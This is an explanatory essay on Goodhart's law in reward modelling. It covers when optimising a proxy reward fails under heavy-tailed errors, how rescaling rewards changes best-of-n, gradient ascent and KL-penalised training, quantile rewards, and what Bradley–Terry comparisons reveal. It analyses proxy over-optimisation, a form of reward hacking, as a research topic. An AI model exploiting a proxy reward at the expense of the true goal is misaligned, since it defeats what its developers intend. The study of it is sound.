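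Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for an error X that is independent of V. If X satisfies a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average V of the accepted options returns to the average V of all options as the cut-off rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted options grows without limit.

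El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring options when V is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, the correlation is zero above a certain cut-off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. With a power-law error, such as a Pareto error with finite variance, the correlation becomes negative. As selection becomes stricter in this case, the average V of the selected options rises at first, then falls back towards the average of all options.

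The table's example shows how the correlation can become negative. With a Pareto error and a cut-off of 10, the accepted good options score 19 on average and the accepted bad ones score 20. A bad option needs a larger error to reach the cut-off, and Pareto errors that pass a higher threshold exceed it by more on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with power-law errors, even a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 can become counterproductive if we accept less than the top 14% of options.

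However, if V has a power-law tail heavier than the error's, the correlation among the top options approaches 1. If the error can depend on V, the result can be much worse than a return to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error's tail is heaviest for the worst options, and stricter selection lowers the average V without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 algorithms that recommend content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy underestimated this shift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The algorithm with the best proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. They consider this suggestive but not compelling evidence that real systems fail in the same way.

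Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two openly available reward models, which people use to train language models, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They consider this a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but doubt that the errors are independent of V in practice.

### Which tail results survive rescaling

Whether a proxy has a heavy tail depends on its scale. If Y has the Pareto distribution above, then log Y exceeds x whenever Y exceeds e^x, which happens with probability e^(−2x). So the logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential, and its tail is not heavy. Conversely, exp turns an exponential variable into a Pareto one.

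But an optimiser that accepts the top-scoring options uses only their ranking. The options with U of at least 10 are the same ones with log U of at least 2.30, so 55% of them are good on either scale. This doesn't contradict the theorem about light-tailed errors, because log U is not the sum of V and an independent error. We have to judge the error's tail on a scale where the error adds to V and is independent of it. The conclusions about the accepted options then hold for every increasing transformation of U.

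For this kind of selection, a light-tailed reward model is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because taking the logarithm of the scores can make a heavy-tailed error look light-tailed without changing which outputs score highest.

Replacing U with a strictly increasing transformation f(U) also preserves the sign of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's correlations in the cases where V lies between 0 and 1, provided that the cut-off is high enough. With an exponential error, the scores of accepted options don't depend on V, so f(U) still has zero correlation with V. With a power-law error, the scores of accepted options with a low V stochastically dominate those of accepted options with a high V. The average of f(U) is therefore higher for the worse options, provided that the averages exist. The correlation stays negative, but its size depends on f.

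Rescaling V leaves the shares in the table unchanged, because they depend only on which options are good. But average V can grow without limit only if V has no upper bound, so that result fails if V is replaced by its sigmoid.

Rescaling U can change an optimiser's choice if it averages U instead of selecting the highest scores, as with gambles A, B and C. Under exp V, the optimiser prefers C for its rare, extreme scores. The same kind of preference underlies Kwa and colleagues' results on penalised training, where a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

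### Averaging over candidate goals

Even when we know every outcome, we may be unsure what the goal is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. A natural response is to average the candidates, which makes the result depend on the numerical values they assign.

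Suppose two goals are equally likely to be the right one, and we know how actions a and b score on each.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Sum | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.39 |
| b | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.61 |

The sum ranks a above b, but the sum of logs reverses the order. As with the two flats, taking logs changes the rate of exchange between the parts.

This remains a problem even if both goals are cardinal, because each has its own arbitrary unit and zero point. If we double all scores on goal 2, the sums become 6 and 7, so b wins. If we instead add 10 to all scores on goal 2, the comparison of plain sums doesn't change, but the sums of logs become 3.78 and 3.22, so a wins by that measure. Comparing plain sums therefore requires only that the goals share a common unit. Comparing sums of logs works with any units, but each goal needs a meaningful zero point.

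The same problem arises when we know the ranking of outcomes but not the right scale. If the candidate scales are V and log V and the outcomes are known, maximising any sum of the two with positive weights selects the best outcome. With gambles, the weights matter. Equal weights favour B over A, by 4.40 to 4.10, but if log V counts ten times as much as V, A wins by 13.99 to 12.46.

We could try to set a common unit by rescaling every goal to run from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues allow a similar normalisation in STARC, though they use it to compare rewards, not to average them. With only a and b available, each action scores 1 on one goal and 0 on the other, so they tie. If we add an action c that scores 0 on goal 1 and 1 on goal 2 before rescaling, the totals become 1 for a and 1.5 for b. Adding c therefore breaks the tie, even though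 nobody should choose c, because a dominates it.

We can avoid the numbers by following whichever goal is most likely to be right. But if goal 1 has a 51% chance of being right, this rule picks option a no matter how terrible a is according to goal 2. Like a quantile maximiser, it ignores how bad the less likely possibilities are.

With equal odds, choosing option a makes sense if the step from 2 to 4 on goal 1 matters more than the step from 1 to 2.5 on goal 2. We can use each goal's numbers to compare steps only on that goal's own scale, so someone has to judge how much a gain on one goal is worth in terms of the other.

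## Which optimisation procedures depend only on the ranking

A procedure that only compares scores behaves the same way when a proxy U is replaced with f(U), for any strictly increasing f. A procedure that averages scores, exponentiates them or follows their slope may behave differently, even when every outcome is known. Whether a designer can safely rescale a proxy therefore depends on the algorithm that maximises it.

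### Search by comparison

Exhaustive search checks every available action and keeps the best one so far. Each step compares two known scores, so the invariance proof applies.

Best-of-n sampling applies the same idea to a random list. A language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI describes using it with WebGPT, a system that browses the web to answer questions. Taking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because WebGPT could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

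Best-of-n samples answers at random, but an answer's chance of selection depends on the scores only through their ranking. Assume there are no ties, and let u be the probability that an answer sampled from the model scores no higher than a given answer. The probability that all n sampled answers score no higher than the given answer is then uⁿ, however the scores are spaced. Selection therefore multiplies the density of answers at u by nuⁿ⁻¹, the derivative of uⁿ.

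This factor also tells us how far best-of-n moves from the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. Here it is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n after selection, the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence for best-of-n is 3.2 when n = 64. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach that divergence, so it suits only mild optimisation.

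Measuring the benefit requires the scale of V as well as U's ranking. Suppose we have four scored answers and want to estimate the expected V of best-of-2. The four answers form six pairs. The answer U ranks lowest wins none of them, and the others win one, two and three, so we average their V values with weights of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. These weights depend only on how U ranks the answers.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, selects some of them, makes random variations of those and repeats. If it always selects the top quarter, for example, it uses only the ranking. Some older genetic algorithms instead select each candidate with a probability proportional to its score. If two candidates are worth 1 and 3, the second is favoured 3 to 1 under V and 7.4 to 1 under exp V. Under log V, the first is never selected, because its score is zero.

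Simulated annealing also uses the scores' numerical values. It sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, with probability exp(−d/T), where d is the drop in score and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, it accepts a move from a candidate with V = 3 to one with V = 1 with probability 14% under V, 33% under log V and about 3 in 100 million under exp V.

Noise can make a rank-based search depend on the numerical values of the scores. If a candidate's score varies from trial to trial, the candidate is a gamble, and the search may average several trials before ranking it against the others. Gamble A, B or C can then rank first, depending on whether the search averages log V, V or exp V.

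### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves in the direction the objective V rises fastest, with steps proportional to the slope. If f has a positive derivative, replacing V with f(V) multiplies the slope by f′(V). The direction at each point and the location of the peaks stay the same, but the steps become longer or shorter.

Suppose V = 10 − x². The search starts at x = 3 and takes steps of 0.1 times the slope. The table shows the value of V it reaches.

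| Steps taken | Ascending V | Ascending log V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 6.31 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 9.03 | 5.88 |

The searches on V and log V both move toward the peak at x = 0, but after five steps the result is much worse with log V. Near the peak, each step covers 20% of the remaining distance under V and only 2% under log V. With exp V, the first step goes to x = 1.37 and the second overshoots to about −924. The slope of exp V there is so close to zero that a computer would round it to zero, and the search would stop there.

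With sufficiently small steps, all three searches follow the same path at different speeds. This is true with any number of variables, since f′(V) multiplies every partial derivative. If the steps instead have a fixed length in the direction of the gradient, the speeds are also the same, because f′(V) cancels, as it did from the marginal rate of substitution.

Optimising V and optimising f(V) no longer follow the same path when training averages over many questions, because each question's gradient is multiplied by its own f′(V). Using log V, for example, gives more weight to the questions that the system currently answers badly. If the system cannot give its best answer to every question at once, the search may also end at a different point than it would with V, however long it runs.

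### Training with a penalty

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model while penalising it for moving too far from the base model, the version they started with. For a single question, the objective is

E[V] − β KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base model and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. V stands here for whatever score the training uses.

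We can find the best policy without calculus. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(V(y)/β) / Z

for each output y, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for V(y) gives β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique best policy.

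Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce either of two outputs, worth 1 and 3. The table gives the odds of the better output under the best policy.

| Score | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 7.4 to 1 | 485 million to 1 |
| log V | 3 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| exp V | 35 million to 1 | about 10⁷⁵ to 1 |

Both outputs have known values, and all three scores rank them the same way. The odds differ because the optimiser chooses a policy instead of a single output, and must trade gains in score against divergence from the base model. Adding a constant to every score leaves the policy unchanged, since the constant cancels in the normalisation by Z. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The objective is therefore cardinal, and a value of β can be interpreted only relative to the unit of the score.

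A closely related method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds a reward for random behaviour. In a one-step choice, this is equivalent to penalising departures from a base policy that picks every action with equal probability. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, warn against justifying the method by treating the exponential of the total reward as proportional to the chance of success and then maximising that chance. Maximising it directly means maximising the average of the exponential, which makes the agent risk-seeking.

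With equal base probabilities and β = 1, penalised training on V gives gambles A, B and C probabilities of 34%, 56% and 9%, in proportion to exp(E[V]). B is the most likely because it has the highest expected V. Maximising the average of exp V would instead select C every time.

Eysenbach and Levine also describe a problem for which a random policy is best. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar otherwise. An agent opens one jar per attempt and cannot remember its earlier attempts. If it opens the left jar with probability q, it needs 0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q) attempts on average. The best q is 2/3, which gives 1.8 attempts. An agent that always opens the left jar never finds the cookie if it is in the right jar.

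In general, the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the chances that the cookie is in each jar. Maximum-entropy training produces these probabilities if the reward for opening a jar is half the logarithm of the chance that the cookie is there. Without the half, the odds of opening the left jar rise from 2:1 to 4:1, and the average number of attempts rises to 2. The task therefore determines the right reward values, including their scale.

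### Replacing scores with quantiles

Converting scores to ranks can make penalised training independent of the reward model's scale. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each answer's score with its quantile q, the share of the base model's answers to the same question that score no higher. An answer that scores at least as high as 90% of them gets 0.9, and any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves q unchanged.

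Training a model to match π* on one answer at a time requires Z, the base model's average of exp(V/β). The method uses quantiles instead of raw scores because they make Z easy to calculate. With raw scores that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β at 0.1, a reliable estimate of Z would take more than 10⁴⁰ sampled answers per question, because rare high scores dominate the average. If the scores are continuous, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so using the quantile as V makes Z exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1).

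The designer still has to choose which function f(q) to use as the reward. Matrenok and colleagues show that this choice stops mattering as β approaches zero if scores are continuous and f is smooth and strictly increasing, with a finite value and a finite, non-zero slope at q = 1. The designer must also multiply β by that slope. The KL divergence between the best policies for any two such functions then shrinks at least in proportion to β.

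A small β concentrates the policy on answers with q close to 1, where f is almost a straight line. The height of the line has no effect because adding a constant to f doesn't change the policy, and rescaling β removes the effect of the line's slope.

For example, q and log q both have a slope of 1 at q = 1. With log q, the best policy's density is proportional to q^(1/β), which is exactly the density of best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. The table compares the average quantile of the two policies' answers.

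| β | Reward q | Reward log q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.667 (best of 2) |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.917 (best of 11) |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.990 (best of 101) |

The result does not make the original scores interchangeable with their quantiles. If V is normally distributed, V rises without limit as q approaches 1, so it does not meet the result's conditions. Training may also stop well short of the best policy. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that log q did slightly worse than q, and they suggest that different transformations lead to different training dynamics.

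The main experiments compared the quantile method with REBEL, which trains on differences between scores from the same reward model. Each algorithm was used to train 225 models, and the best were selected on separate validation data. On AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark, the quantile method had the higher win rate after correction for answer length in all four combinations of model and dataset. The smallest gap was 44.4% against 40.7%, and the largest was 49.8% against 39.5%. On programming problems, the quantile method's solutions passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 26.1% for REBEL's.

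Discarding the spacing of the scores therefore did no obvious harm. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of spacing, because REBEL learns from pairs of answers and the quantile method learns from single answers. Quantiles also put all questions on a common scale, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 counts equally for a question about medicine and a request for a joke.

### Rewards collected over several steps

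When an agent collects rewards over time, the ranking of individual rewards is neither sufficient nor necessary for finding the best policy. Suppose an agent can stop at once or continue. If it continues, it can then work or rest before the task ends. The table gives the reward for each action, and rewards are not discounted.

| Reward function | Stop | Continue | Work | Rest | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
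| Original | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Continue, then work (total 6) |
| Squared | 25 | 9 | 9 | 1 | Stop (total 25) |
| Rearranged | 6 | −10 | 20 | 18 | Continue, then work (total 10) |

Squaring the four rewards preserves their ranking but changes the best policy, because it applies to each reward before they are summed. The best policy stays the same under the transformation in the last row, even though the ranking of the rewards changes.

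Skalse and colleagues characterise all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given environment. We can assign any new value to each state, as long as we choose the new rewards to fit. For every action, the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state must equal the current state's value if the action was originally optimal, and be less than it otherwise. In the last row of the table, the starting state has a value of 10 and the state after continuing has a value of 20. Continuing gives −10 + 20 = 10, which equals the starting state's value, while stopping gives 6.

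Far fewer changes preserve the ranking of all policies. In the example, continuing and then resting is worse than stopping under the original rewards (4 versus 5) but better under the rearranged ones (8 versus 6). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove which changes preserve this ranking and which preserve policies that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best.

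| What must stay the same | Allowed changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| The best policies | Any change that meets the condition above |
| The ranking of all policies | Potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant |
| Policies that weight actions by the exponential of their value, at a fixed temperature | Potential shaping and redistribution |

Redistribution, which STARC distances also ignore, leaves the average reward for each state and action unchanged. For example, it can replace an equal chance of a reward of 0 or 10 with a sure 5. The last row does not allow multiplication, for the same reason that doubling V changed the odds under the penalty.

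A designer who expects training to find a best policy can use any change in the first row. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often fail to find one, so preserving the whole ranking of policies may be prudent. Their results also assume a fixed environment. For example, if the odds of winning 10 rise from 50% to 90%, the gamble is worth 9 on average, and replacing it with a sure 5 is no longer harmless.

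Some systems rescale the values they learn instead of the rewards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In Atari video games, these values can differ enormously in size, which makes them hard for a neural network to learn. In 2018, Tobias Pohlen and colleagues at DeepMind had their agent learn a compressed value h(Q) in place of the value Q. For values of zero or more,

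h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1 + 0.01z.

To update an action's value, the agent undoes the compression h on the next value, discounts the result, adds the reward and applies h again. Pohlen and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment, these updates converge to h(Q), where Q is the correct uncompressed value. Since h is strictly increasing, the best actions under h(Q) are the same as under Q.

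In a random environment, the agent averages compressed totals, and this can change the best action. Suppose one action gives a sure 3 and another gives 7 or 0 with equal odds. The second has the higher average, 3.5, but its compressed totals average 0.95, compared with 1.03 for the sure 3. The agent therefore chooses the sure 3, because compression has made it risk-averse.

MuZero, a 2020 DeepMind system that learned board games and Atari games, uses almost the same function and also averages on the compressed scale, which can change how it ranks gambles. The version of DreamerV3 that Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2025 avoids this problem while still handling both large and small values. It predicts a probability for each of a set of exponentially spaced values, then uses those probabilities to average the values in their original units.

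### How comparisons become numbers

Most of these procedures need scores, but people who judge a language model's answers usually just say which of two is better. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and long used to rank sports teams, turns such comparisons into scores. If answers i and j have scores r_i and r_j, it gives the probability that a person prefers i as

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

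The odds of preferring i to j are therefore exp(r_i − r_j). If 90% of people prefer i, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference in scores is log 9, or 2.20. Adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions that lead to this formula. Each answer has a fixed true score. Each person adds a personal bias to each score and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails.

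If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, a 90% majority corresponds to a score difference of 1.28 and a 99% majority to 2.33, compared with 2.20 and 4.60 under Bradley–Terry. The ratio between the two score differences is 1.82 under the normal distribution and 2.09 under Bradley–Terry, so neither set of scores is an affine transformation of the other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a more general model of uncertain rewards, under specific assumptions about their distributions.

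Skalse and colleagues conclude that people's mistakes can reveal cardinal information, whereas error-free choices reveal only a ranking, however many comparisons people make. If people make mistakes exactly as Bradley–Terry describes, they err more often when two options are close in value, so the error rate indicates the size of the difference. This inference depends on the precise form of the mistakes and on having enough comparisons to know each probability exactly.

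Savage's boy with the pony and the two bicycles shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose he picks the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55% of the time, and the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that he picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one about 60% of the time, although he always picks the better one. When the choices come from many people, the scores may also measure agreement more than importance. If everyone slightly prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, the difference in scores is infinite. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another on a matter of life and death, the difference is only 0.41.

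Reward models also have far less data than the sports leagues for which people first used the method. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas each answer in a reward model's data typically appears in one. Nobody observes how often people prefer one answer to another, so a neural network has to predict scores from what similar answers have in common.

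### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to learn a strictly increasing transformation of the true reward, because its purpose is to identify good answers. As an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model, they propose an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer wins its comparison.

This can work, for example, when opponents are drawn at random from a fixed pool and Bradley–Terry holds, because an answer's chance of winning then rises with its score. With a pool of three answers scoring 0, 1 and 6, answers with those scores win 26%, 41% and 83% of the time, counting a match against an equal as half a win. These win rates rank the answers correctly, but the gap between the top two is 2.7 times the gap between the bottom two, whereas in the original scores it is 5 times.

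One study compared three implementations of reward models in over 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling answers, six levels of annotation noise, four amounts of data and five random seeds. It concluded that classifiers are an effective and more flexible alternative to Bradley–Terry. The argument is sound for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring answer to each question, but not for penalised training, where changing the spacing of the scores changes the best policy.

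In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) find a further problem with relying on order, this time with the speed of training. They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly, and its reward variance as the variance of its scores over the answers that the language model currently gives. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have very low variance if it gives nearly the same score to all the likely answers.

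Their first theorem gives a lower bound on how long gradient-based training takes to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's score.

To see why, suppose the language model has one adjustable number θ(y) for each answer y, and the probability π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). The slope of the average score with respect to θ(y) is π(y) times the amount by which y's score exceeds the average. If training follows this slope, the expected true reward initially grows at the rate

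Σ π(y)² (V(y) − E[V]) (U(y) − E[U]),

where U is the reward model's score. When likely answers all score close to the average, almost every term is tiny.

Suppose a bad, a fair and a good answer have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the language model gives them with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The table compares three reward models with the same range of scores. The last column gives the initial growth in true reward relative to training on the true reward itself.

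| Scores for bad, fair and good | Accuracy | Reward variance | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 100% | 0.067 | 1 |
| 0, 0.01, 1 | 100% | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | 67% | 0.248 | 2.0 |

The second reward model ranks all the answers correctly but gives the two likely ones nearly equal rewards, so training is about 40 times slower at first. The third reverses the top two answers, but training with it is initially twice as fast as with the true reward. The language model would eventually settle on the fair answer, so the third reward model is the better choice only if training stops early enough.

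Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison for language models with a separate adjustable number for each answer. From any starting point, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward if the proxy had higher variance.

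The same reward model can also suit one language model and not another. If the bad answer has a probability of 0.01 and the other two are equally likely, training on scores of 0, 0.01 and 1 increases the true reward about twice as fast as training on the true scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant would also speed up training, but Razin and colleagues normalise the scores so that variance measures how well a reward model separates answers. Normalisation removes differences in unit but not the uneven spacing in the table's second row. That spacing would not affect best-of-n.

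In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), Whitfill and Slocum question whether comparisons contain enough information to identify the best language model. Improvements often conflict, since training a model to be more accurate on one question may worsen its style on another. Suppose users are equally likely to ask a medical question or request a poem, and everyone prefers model M's medical answer and model P's poem. The table shows two sets of values that fit these comparisons equally well.

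| | M, medical | P, medical | M, poem | P, poem | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of values | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 | M |
| Second set of values | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 | P |

No number of comparisons between answers to the same question can show whether M or P is better here, because that depends on the sizes of the two improvements. Each model is a gamble over the questions users might ask.

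Sun and colleagues suggest also comparing answers to different questions, which could sometimes help. If people rank M's medical answer first, then P's poem, M's poem and P's medical answer, the gap between the medical answers contains the gap between the poems, so M is better than P under any numbers that fit this ranking. But if people rank both medical answers above both poems, the gaps do not overlap and the ranking does not determine whether M or P is better. The sizes of the gaps could be inferred from people's mistakes, as Skalse and colleagues showed, but only if people err in the way the model assumes.

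Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better answer, as a measure of how much better they thought it was. Models trained with this information received higher ratings and scored better on benchmarks based on human preferences. The result supports collecting magnitudes, though payments measure them only if money is worth the same in every comparison, as with the housewife's appliances. A rich person may also offer more than a poor person for an improvement that matters less to her. Whitfill and Slocum suggest giving everyone a fixed budget in future work, or inferring magnitudes from choices between lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.
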